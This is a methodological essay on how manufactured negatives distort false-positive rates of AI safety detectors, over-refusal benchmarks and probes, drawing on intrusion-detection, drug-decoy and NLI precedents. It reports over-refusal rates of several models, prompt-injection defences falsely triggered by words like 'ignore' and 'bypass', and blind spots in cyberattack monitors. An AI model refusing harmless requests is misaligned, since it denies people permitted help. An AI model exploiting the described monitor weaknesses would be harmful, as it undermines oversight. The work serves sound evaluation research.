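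A filter can hide errors that are peculiar to one model. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 53.6% of the sexual prompts in the full set but only 15.1% of those in the hard subset. Other models had seldom refused the prompts that Gemini refused, so the filter removed most of them.

Researchers had noticed these effects before anyone applied such filters to refusals. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four language-understanding tests and removed the questions that were easy for an "adversary" model. They repeated this with 18 adversaries. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary was used. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did especially badly if it was built on the same pretrained model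 as the adversary. Filtering also increased the share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A refusal filter will likewise increase the share of disputed prompts if models tend to refuse them.

Designers can filter with models they do not intend to rank, as *SSP-Bench* does. This removes the extra penalty on filter models, but the general rise in the false-positive rate remains, and ranked models closely related to the filter models may still be at a disadvantage.

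Some methods go beyond filtering and search for refusals. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) has a model modify a harmless instruction until the target model becomes likely to refuse it. One of the modifying model's instructions is to add a related controversial topic while keeping the request harmless. ORFuzz, which Zhang and colleagues built after their user study, starts from prompts in earlier datasets that models had already refused. Some of these come from OR-Bench's hard subset, which had already been filtered for refusals. These searches are good for finding faults to fix, but the refusal rate on their output mostly measures how well the search worked, and it will rise if the search runs longer.

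Filtering can also lower the measured false-positive rate. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, using low-stakes conversations as the negatives. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those scored 4 to 7, along with any that GPT-4o was unsure about, from both the training and test sets. This makes the labels cleaner, but real traffic also contains conversations like the ones removed, and a detector will probably make more mistakes on those.

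### Alarming words, narrow topics and tidy writing

Prompts in safety datasets contain alarming words more often than real users' prompts do. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most common words and phrases in the harmful requests of AdvBench and HarmBench and found far too many that openly signal bad intentions. A real thief rarely asks for a tutorial on how to "commit identity theft". The count covers only harmful prompts, but a harmless prompt that closely resembles one of them will tend to use the same words.

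The number of trigger words in a prompt can affect the FPR by itself. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. These percentages imply 113 prompts per group, so false alarms rose from 2 to 12, which is unlikely to be chance. The rises for two other guards, from 0 to 4 and from 1 to 3, could easily be chance. Two more guards flagged nothing in any group. Using three trigger words in every prompt instead of one would therefore make Granite's FPR six times as high without changing the scores of some other guards.

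The false-positive rate can also depend on the text around a trigger word. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection on 61 harmless samples that contained words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". A defence called StruQ refused 70–71% of them, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Another, SecAlign, refused 3.3–6.7% when the surrounding text had nothing to do with security and 45–65% when it did. Because these rates apply to text with trigger words, a developer estimating the rate for ordinary traffic would have to know how often harmless messages contain such words, and in which contexts.

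The choice of topics can raise or lower the false-positive rate. On OR-Bench's full set, Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of prompts overall, but 21.4% of those about illegal acts and only 1.8% of the sexual ones. A benchmark limited to either topic would therefore give a misleading picture of how often the model over-refuses overall.

Tidy wording probably lowers the false-positive rate, though the evidence is indirect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. Some conversations were synthetic, and others were "real samples" from existing datasets. The table gives the median AUC for each of the three things the probes were trained to detect.

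| What the probe detects | Transfer between kinds, synthetic | Transfer between kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies that could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on one kind of synthetic conversation performed well on the others, which suggests that the synthetic kinds resemble each other more than the real kinds do. Leaving one synthetic kind out of training is therefore an easier test than it seems. The figures are AUCs, so they don't show how much lower the FPR would be at any particular threshold.

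Using several generators may not solve this. Checkervarty measured how many synthetic samples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement. The choice of generator, the probed model and the prompt's level of detail together explained less than 10% of the variation in that number, while the property being probed for and the kind of conversation used for testing explained 42–45%. A designer with a limited budget would usually gain more from adding kinds of harmless conversation than from adding generators, particularly for a property like instruction-following, where training on one kind of conversation helps little with the others.

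### Generators related to the tested model

A model may do better on a test it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then translate all the texts into English. When an independent metric scored the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

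Xu and colleagues attribute part of this bias to repetition. Texts from the same model resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed and the model was instructed to vary its writing. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. Selecting more diverse texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Silencer* (2025) adjusted for difficulty by comparing each model with reference models, and also found that benchmarks written by a model favour that model.

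A similar bias in over-refusal tests would lower the FPR of the generator and related models. A model told to write harmless requests will write ones it treats as harmless, so it is unlikely to refuse them later. Neither paper tested this, however, and Xu and colleagues found that the models' distinctive habits were minimal in languages with plenty of training data, so the effect could be small for English safety prompts.

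Mixtral wrote OR-Bench's prompts, and the three other models from the same company, Mistral, refused only 1.4% to 2.6% of the full set. These low rates may reflect the models' low overall caution rather than their kinship with Mixtral. An early Mistral model also refused under 2% of XSTest's handwritten safe prompts, and the three models on OR-Bench answered between 20% and 27% of its toxic prompts. A better test of whether kinship matters would have several generators write negatives to the same specification and check whether each model refuses its own prompts less often than its overall caution predicts.

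### Training on the generator that writes the test

Developers often use public over-refusal sets as training data. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) used 1,000 of the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset to reduce false refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained on OR-Bench's easier prompts, mixed in equal numbers with ordinary harmless requests. This is a sensible way to make a model less cautious, but a low refusal rate on OR-Bench afterwards is weak evidence about harmless requests in general. That is true even if none of the test prompts were in the training data, because the same generator wrote the training and test prompts with the same instructions.

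Randomly splitting one dataset means that the false-positive rate (FPR) is measured on negatives from the same source as the training data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) took roughly 100,000 plain prompts from WildJailbreak, trained a probe on 80% of them and kept 10% for testing. The harmless prompts in both sets came from one GPT-4 pipeline. The resulting FPR measures how often the probe flags more harmless prompts from that pipeline, just as the 0.8% rate on Enron's test emails measured how often Fomin's probe flagged more Enron emails.

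A stricter check would be to hold out a whole generator, as is done with whole datasets. A developer could train on negatives from two generators and test on negatives from a third. Because generators resemble one another, the measured false-positive rate would still be too low, so at least one held-out set should consist of real messages.

### Writing both classes with one generator

If source shortcuts arise because harmless and harmful items come from different places, one remedy is to have the same model write both. When it writes equal numbers of each, with instructions that differ only in the harm itself, its stock phrases and typical sentence lengths are equally common in both classes, so a detector can't use them to predict the label.

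The generator may write the two classes differently. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the high-stakes and the low-stakes conversations for their training set. Its first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so they had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a classifier based only on which words a text contains, and removed conversations it could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Such a filter can't remove clues in word order, tone or structure.

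Pairing each harmful item with a similar harmless one controls for topic more tightly. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a position, so a detector can't separate them by topic. Adding such pairs to a model's training data sharply reduced its refusals of harmless boundary prompts, while its refusal rate on prompts it was supposed to refuse stayed high. Checkervarty applies the same idea to replies. In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that reacts only to the topic does no better than chance.

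However, a harmless prompt can have the same grammar as a harmful one and still be a poor negative example. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) used a language model to rewrite AdvBench prompts as harmless ones with as few changes as possible. A request for instructions on making "a bomb or other explosive device" became one about "a cake or other dessert device". The harmless version would be useless as a hard negative because a detector can separate the two by the word "bomb" alone. It would also be unrealistic as an ordinary negative because users are unlikely to ask for a "dessert device".

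Matching harmless items to harmful ones makes the two classes resemble each other, but it doesn't make either resemble what users send. How far the set is from real traffic still depends on the generator. Matching may also raise the false-positive rate, because a set in which every harmless item has a harmful counterpart contains only sensitive topics, while most real messages are about something else.

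The probes of McKenzie and colleagues show how much distortion can remain after careful matching. The researchers tested them on six outside datasets, five of them natural text. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR on that data, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They concluded that neither could serve as the only monitor where false positives would directly affect users. Adding as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting, half of them low-stakes, noticeably improved the probe's AUC.

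## What manufactured negatives did in earlier fields

Researchers made their own negative examples long before language models could write them. Network engineers simulated harmless traffic, and chemists picked out molecules they presumed would not work as drugs. Later studies replaced those negatives with more realistic ones, or hid part of the input from the system, and measured how much the scores changed. These changes give some idea of how large the error from manufactured negatives can get.

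### Simulated network traffic

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real network traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base instead. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes software that imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other computers. The designers matched the volume of traffic, the mix of services and the daily pattern to measurements from a real base. They then added more than 200 attacks. The systems tested raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

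McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that matching these statistics doesn't show that a system will raise false alarms at the same rate on simulated and real traffic. McHugh found no sign that anyone had checked, and argued that "the burden is on the experimenter" to do so. The simulation also seems to have left out the large amount of "crud" on real networks, such as malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, which a detector might reasonably flag. McHugh estimated the simulation's traffic at a few tens of kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. A detector with the same false-positive rate on both could raise ten times as many false alarms a day in that building as on the simulated network.

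To see how much the simulation mattered, Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that never occurred in the training traffic. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The best systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught 40–55%, with up to 100 false alarms. Versions that read the sender's address also caught attacks on public web and mail servers, where an unfamiliar address should not have indicated an attack because new senders contact such servers all the time.

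Mahoney and Chan then mixed an equal amount of real traffic from a university department's server into both the training and test data. The address detector caught no attacks. It raised no false alarms either, presumably because the addresses of real visitors had already covered every value of the byte during training. A version that read a packet's time-to-live counter went from 24 attacks caught and 4 false alarms to 5 attacks caught and 43 false alarms. Another still caught 4 attacks, but its false alarms rose from 0 to 1,664. Judged on false alarms alone, the address detector would seem to have improved on real traffic, so an FPR should be reported with the true-positive rate (TPR) from the same test.

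The simulated traffic was too regular. Its connections came from only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. Its web requests named five browsers, while the real ones named 807 programs and sometimes contained misspelled standard headers. The attacks also came from different machines than the background traffic, so many hostile packets had a time-to-live value one lower than harmless ones. A detector could exploit that difference, much as prompt-attack detectors can exploit cues to which dataset a prompt came from.

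The experiment also covered five more serious detectors, four of which Mahoney and Chan had developed. They counted a detection as plausible if the feature that triggered it was related to how the attack works.

| Detector | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | Plausible | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
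| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Each detector had a fixed allowance of false alarms (200 for SPADE, 100 for the others), so worse performance on realistic traffic shows up as missed attacks. All five lost more than half their detections. Most of the lost detections were implausible, but some plausible ones were lost too, because odd values in harmless traffic can hide an attack or use up the allowance.

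The real traffic came from one server and contained some attacks, which may have masked some of the simulated ones, but this is unlikely to make a one-byte detector credible. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes the DARPA data as still widely used despite its known artifacts.

### Real negatives that were too easy

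Negatives recorded from real traffic can mislead too. Some malware finds its controller by generating long lists of domain names and trying each one. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, examined classifiers meant to separate such names from harmless ones. The negatives were real failed lookups from a university network, and 7.64% of them were not valid domain names. Every malicious example was valid, since malware can't reach its controller through an invalid name. A classifier could therefore label the invalid negatives correctly just by checking validity.

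When Drichel and Meyer removed the invalid names, kept one example per registered domain and retrained the classifier, its false positive rate rose from 0.26% to 4.24%. The invalid names probably explain little of the increase. Even if the original classifier had scored all of them correctly, removing them from the test would have raised its false positive rate only to 0.28%. Repetition is a more likely cause. Many of the harmless names belonged to the same domains, such as the university's own, so the test included domains the classifier had seen in training.

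Removing repeated examples can make the FPR higher than it would be in real use. The most restricted classifier, which read only the registered part of each name, had an FPR of 10.5% with one example per domain. A classifier of the same design had an FPR of 0.5% on 311 million failed lookups from a company's network, where common domains count as often as they occur. The network and period also differed, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. A prompt benchmark without duplicates likewise gives a question that one person asked as much weight as one that thousands asked.

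### Decoy molecules

Drug developers use software to predict which molecules will bind to a given protein. Testing the software requires molecules that bind, called actives, and molecules that don't. Few molecules have been experimentally confirmed not to bind, so benchmark designers use decoys, which are molecules they presume don't bind. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark, has 22,886 actives and over a million decoys for 102 proteins. Its designers chose the chemical equivalent of hard negatives, decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives but with different structures.

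Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on DUD-E and got an average AUC of 0.98 when telling actives from decoys. They then replaced the protein with a single dummy atom, and the average AUC was still 0.98. Whether a molecule binds depends on the protein, so the networks must have been using something else. For many proteins, training on five actives and five decoys was enough to get a high score.

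Actives for one protein tend to resemble each other, and the rules for choosing decoys gave the decoys a recognisable pattern too. To remove that pattern, Chen and colleagues replaced the decoys with actives for other proteins. For networks trained on one protein and tested on an unrelated one, the average AUC fell from 0.618 to 0.500, which is chance. For networks tested on the protein they were trained on, it fell only from 0.983 to 0.927, because the actives still looked alike. A safety benchmark could have the same problem if its harmful prompts all read the same way, even after real negatives replace its synthetic ones.

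DUD-E's decoys came from a database of molecules, but generated decoys turned out to be better. Imrie, Bradley and Deane (2021), in *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning*, trained a neural network to design decoys that matched each active more closely. A classifier given only six basic physical properties had an average AUC of 0.80 with the original decoys and 0.68 with the generated ones. The AUC of a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits the protein, fell from 0.70 to 0.63.

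Some of that fall could be because some of the generated decoys really do bind. Imrie and colleagues found no added risk of this, but they judged by structural similarity to known actives, without laboratory tests. Similarly, a higher refusal rate on more closely matched prompts could be partly because some of those prompts really are harmful.

These artifacts matter most for systems trained on the benchmark. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a 2022 review, reports the view that DUD-E can still serve as an independent test set. Chen and colleagues' results fit this view. Two neural networks trained on a different collection averaged 0.71 and 0.63 on DUD-E, no better than the docking program's 0.73, so they had evidently not learned the shortcuts.

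### Models that saw half of each item

Natural language inference tests give a model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and ask whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

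The workers habitually used words such as "nobody" to write contradictions and generic words such as "outdoors" to write implied sentences, perhaps because "outdoors" appeared in the example in their instructions. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same hypothesis-only approach on ten datasets and beat guessing on several.

The wording of sentences written by language models can reveal their labels even more than the wording of sentences written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the crowd workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses predicted the correct label for 86–96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears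 in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions.

Proebsting and Poliak agreed with GPT-4's labels slightly more often than with the crowd workers' (94.3% against 92.7%), yet GPT-4's sentences were the easiest to classify from the hypothesis alone. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on other human-written ones (72%), so GPT-4 seems to exaggerate patterns already present in human writing.

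Those sentences were unfiltered, and a more careful process can do better. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied benchmarks in which a model must choose the right caption for an image over a wrong one. Simple rules had produced the wrong captions, and many were nonsensical or ungrammatical. Text-only models outscored leading models that saw the image. *SugarCrepe* improved on these captions by having ChatGPT write more fluent wrong ones, then filtering them to balance out the clues that a text-only model could use.

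### A partial-input test for prompts

The experiments on molecules, sentences and captions all use a partial-input test. The researcher hides a part of each item that the label depends on, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether the classifier does better than guessing on new items. If it does, the dataset has an artifact.

A harmless prompt has no premise to hide, so the researcher has to choose what to remove:

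- If the labels apply to replies, hide the replies and train on the prompts.
- If harmful and harmless prompts share topics, keep only the first few words. These may reveal that the harmful prompts ask for plans and the harmless ones for descriptions.
- For other prompts, mask the nouns, verbs and adjectives. This leaves the length, punctuation and sentence structure, which should say little about harm.

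The test needs the benchmark's harmful prompts as well as its negatives. All rewrites of one seed must go in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising the seed.

Beating chance is less conclusive for prompts than for SNLI. An SNLI hypothesis alone can't determine its label, but people who want something harmful may write differently from people who don't. A developer should run the same test on real harmful and harmless prompts if they can. If the classifier gets 65% right on real prompts and 90% on the benchmark, the extra 25 points probably come from how the benchmark was made.

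Gururangan and colleagues also used the partial-input classifier to split the test set. One leading model was right on 93.4% of the items the classifier got right from the hypothesis alone, but on only 72.7% of the others. The same split works for false positives. Suppose a partial-input classifier correctly labels 80% of a benchmark's negatives, and a detector flags 0.2% of those and 3% of the rest. The overall FPR is 0.76%, but the rate could be several times higher on real messages that lack the clues. The 3% isn't an estimate of the real rate either, because some of the prompts the classifier mislabeled contain clues that wrongly suggest harm.

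A dataset can pass the test and still have artifacts. In SNLI, 8.8% of the implied hypotheses use only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. This clue is visible only to someone who has both sentences. Deleting the easy items doesn't reliably remove artifacts. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such clues across the labels instead.

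### Healthy volunteers

Medical researchers met a similar problem with real negatives. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, investigated why many medical tests did well in early studies and then disappointed doctors. One reason was that the studies compared plainly ill people with healthy volunteers, an easy distinction for a test. In a clinic, a test has to separate people who have the disease, some only mildly, from people who have similar symptoms for another reason.

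A study's spectrum is the range of patients it includes, and both the TPR and the FPR depend on that range. One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal colon cancer. Its blood level distinguished patients with advanced cancer from healthy people well, but it missed many early cancers and was often raised in patients with other diseases.

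Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of such effects from 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher for more accurate tests:

DOR = [TPR ÷ (1 − TPR)] ÷ [FPR ÷ (1 − FPR)]

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as those in studies of the patients a clinic would test. If the whole difference came from the false positive rate, a reported rate of 1% would correspond to about 2.9% in the clinic. The negatives probably account for only part of the difference, because severe cases also raise the true positive rate.

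Whether ordinary negatives make a safety detector look better than it is in this way depends on which messages it receives. Doctors mostly test people who have symptoms, so healthy volunteers are the wrong comparison. A detector that reads every message is more like a screening programme, in which most people are healthy, so ordinary negatives are appropriate. But some systems send only suspicious messages to a second, more expensive detector. Like a doctor's test, that detector is used on cases that already look suspicious, so its FPR on ordinary negatives would greatly underestimate its FPR in use.

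### When synthetic training data worked

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report a much better result for synthetic data. They trained a generator on records of network traffic, trained an intrusion detector on the generator's output, and tested the detector on original records. On the CICIDS2017 dataset, the detector had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for one trained on original records.

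The same method failed badly on two other datasets. Vela and Pellicer don't give FPRs, so the ones in the table are calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall. The CICIDS2017 figures have too few decimal places for this calculation. The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, averaged over the traffic features. Lower values mean that the synthetic records resemble the originals more closely.

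| Dataset | F1, original training data | F1, synthetic training data | FPR, original | FPR, synthetic | Mean KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.38 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.4% | 16% | 0.41 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 2.8% | 94% | 0.34 |

The synthetic records resembled the originals most closely on Kitsune, yet the detector wrongly flagged almost everything there. Checking similarity one feature at a time evidently missed the differences that mattered. Vela and Pellicer blame a shortage of features and recommend at least 30 numeric ones, but results were also poor on UNSW-NB15, which has 45 features.

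Even the good result provides little evidence about synthetic test negatives, because the synthetic records were used only for training. A detector can learn a good boundary from training examples in the wrong proportions, but wrong proportions in the test set directly change the FPR, which is an average over the test negatives. Checking synthetic test negatives would require keeping the detector fixed and comparing its FPR on synthetic and real items.

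Vela and Pellicer's generator also had an advantage over the generators behind most over-refusal benchmarks. It learned from records in the same dataset that supplied the test, while they worked from harmful seeds or written categories. The "real" traffic in CICIDS2017 was partly artificial, because its creators produced the harmless part with software that imitated the behaviour of 25 users.

### What carries over to prompts

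The sizes of these errors don't carry over to AI safety benchmarks. Most of the systems that failed had learned what "harmless" looks like from the manufactured negatives. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a detector may never have trained on the benchmark's negatives, so it has had less chance to learn their quirks. A guard classifier or probe trained on a public over-refusal set has had much the same chance to learn them as the networks trained on DUD-E.

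A developer can easily adapt Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector to a prompt benchmark by testing rules unrelated to harm, such as flagging prompts above a certain length or prompts that begin with an unusual word. If one of these rules scores nearly as well as the serious detectors, the benchmark can't support claims about any of those detectors. The test takes minutes and requires no real conversations.

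Mixing in real negatives takes more care. Mahoney and Chan altered some of the real traffic or the detectors so that a detector couldn't treat real and simulated traffic separately. The equivalent for prompts is to give real and synthetic ones the same formatting and system prompt. Mahoney and Chan also kept the simulated harmless traffic when they added real traffic. A developer whose harmful prompts are synthetic should likewise keep some synthetic negatives, so that a model's writing style doesn't become a sign of harm.

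## One detector measured on several kinds of negatives

Users send many kinds of harmless message, and a detector wrongly flags some kinds far more often than others. Its false-positive rate (FPR) on real traffic is the average over those kinds, weighted by how common each one is:

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of harmless messages that belong to the first kind, FPR₁ is the detector's false positive rate on that kind, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose 99% of harmless messages are ordinary and the detector flags 0.1% of them. The other 1% are close to the boundary, and it flags 15% of those. The overall FPR is 0.099% + 0.15%, or about 0.25%. Testing only on ordinary negatives would give less than half the overall FPR, and testing only on hard negatives would give about sixty times the overall FPR.

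The overall FPR depends on the shares as much as the rates. If 2% of harmless messages were near the boundary instead of 1%, the overall FPR would be 0.40%, and if only 0.1% were, it would be 0.11%. A benchmark can't supply these shares, but a developer can bound the overall rate with even a rough limit on them. In this example, if the developer is confident that near-boundary messages make up no more than 2% of harmless traffic, that bound is 0.40%.

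The hard set can also be fairly small. With 150 near-boundary items, the 15% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, but the formula multiplies this by 1%, so it adds only about 0.03 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate. The ordinary set has to be much larger because its standard error counts almost in full.

This calculation assumes that each rate comes from messages like the ones users send. If users' near-boundary questions trigger the detector 15% of the time and synthetic versions trigger it 30% of the time, using the synthetic rate in the formula gives 0.40% instead of 0.25%.

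### Sixteen classifiers and four harmless sets

Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Thirteen were probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three were Gemini models with a prompt asking them to judge the text. All 16 read the same four sets of harmless prompts:

- The general set has 33,132 short prompts. The wider collection behind it mixes user traffic with capability tests and synthetic prompts written for other purposes, but the test part contains only coding prompts.
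- The long set has 812 coding requests taken from the general set and padded with related code, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).
- The expert set consists of short security questions that specialists selected and labelled, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw.
- The synthetic set consists of conversations about security in which the user never turns malicious.

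The expert set probably has 149 items and the synthetic set 61, because across the 16 classifiers, all but one of the expert percentages are multiples of 1/149 and all the synthetic ones are multiples of 1/61. The table gives FPRs for nine of the classifiers and the share of short attack prompts each one missed.

| Classifier | General | Long | Expert | Synthetic | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
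| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 16.01% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.50% | 14.75% | 11.37% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 5.37% | 6.56% | 9.74% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 9.98% |
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 13.69% |
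| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 9.51% |

(The selected probe is the one that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments. An automated search program called AlphaEvolve designed the probe below it.)

Every classifier had a much higher FPR on the expert and synthetic sets than on the general one. The expert rate was nearly fifty times the general rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about ten times for the selected probe, and about five times for the MultiMax probe. Because the ratio varies so much, a developer can't estimate a classifier's general rate by dividing its rate on hard negatives by a fixed number.

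The order of the classifiers changes too. Across all 16, the rank correlation between the general and synthetic rates is 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.43 between the general and expert rates, and 0.59 between the expert and synthetic rates. With so few classifiers, a correlation of 0.44 could be due to chance (the 95% interval is about −0.07 to 0.77). Some of the agreement is also uninformative, since a probe with a low threshold will flag more of every kind of negative.

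Eight of the sixteen classifiers flagged the synthetic negatives at a higher rate than the experts' questions, and the other eight flagged them at a lower rate. The sets are too small to show which kind is harder for any typical classifier. Flash, for example, flagged 12 of 61 synthetic items (95% interval 12–31%) and 21 of 149 expert ones (9–21%).

The expert questions are also short, while the synthetic items are whole conversations, and length has a large effect on some probes. The two linear probes in the table score each token in the same way, but one averages the scores over the whole text and the other takes the highest value of a running average. Their general rates are almost equal, at 1.05% and 1.01%, but their synthetic rates are 8.20% and 75.41%. A longer text gives a running average more chances to reach a high value, so the second probe may be reacting to length rather than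 to features of synthetic writing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need conversations written by experts or short questions written by a model.

Length alone explains the MultiMax probe's result on the long set even more clearly. The requests came from the general set, where the probe's FPR was 1.12%, and padding them with code raised it to 82.14%. If 0.5% of harmless prompts were like these, they would add 0.41 percentage points to the overall FPR. A developer who had tested only the other three sets would have expected an overall FPR between 1% and 10%, and would not have known that a missing kind of prompt could trigger the probe four times out of five. The padding is artificial, though, because Gemini reproduced the repositories from memory, whereas a real user's code would normally be relevant to the task.

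Training on similar examples may have helped the probes on the synthetic set. Their training data included both kinds of hard negative, while the Gemini models only had a prompt. Ten of the 13 probes had a lower FPR than all three Gemini models on the synthetic set, but only three did on the expert set. Training may have helped more on the synthetic set because synthetic conversations resemble one another more than experts' questions do, but this is a guess because there were only 61 test items.

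Flash has a lower false-alarm rate than the selected probe on general prompts (0.3% against 0.7%) but a higher one on expert questions (14.09% against 6.71%). The mixture formula gives equal overall rates when about 5% of harmless traffic resembles the expert questions. Flash raises fewer false alarms below that share, and the probe raises fewer above it. Developers of a general coding assistant and of a tool sold to security companies could therefore choose different detectors based on the same table.

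### Weighing one false alarm against another

Kramár and colleagues gave general false positives a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false positives on hard negatives a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on general prompts therefore counts as much as 10 extra points of missed attacks or 25 extra points of false positives on hard negatives.

These weights reflect both how bad each error is and, roughly, how often each kind of prompt occurs. If a false alarm is equally bad whoever receives it, the weights on the two kinds of harmless prompt should be proportional to their shares of traffic. A ratio of 50 to 2 would then fit traffic in which about 4% of harmless prompts are hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by the rarity of real attacks, but don't present them as an estimate of traffic.

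However, the weight of 2 affected only the final score, not the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on the validation data, which contained no hard negatives, although the training and test data did. They used only general prompts and short attacks, weighted 10 to 1, so the probes' rates on hard negatives depend on thresholds chosen for other material. The general prompts in the validation data included no coding prompts, while those in the test data were all coding prompts.

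Those by-products are sensitive to the weights. Kramár and colleagues also report results with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds.

| Selected probe | Weight of 5 on missed attacks | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, general | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| FPR, expert | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| FPR, synthetic | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |

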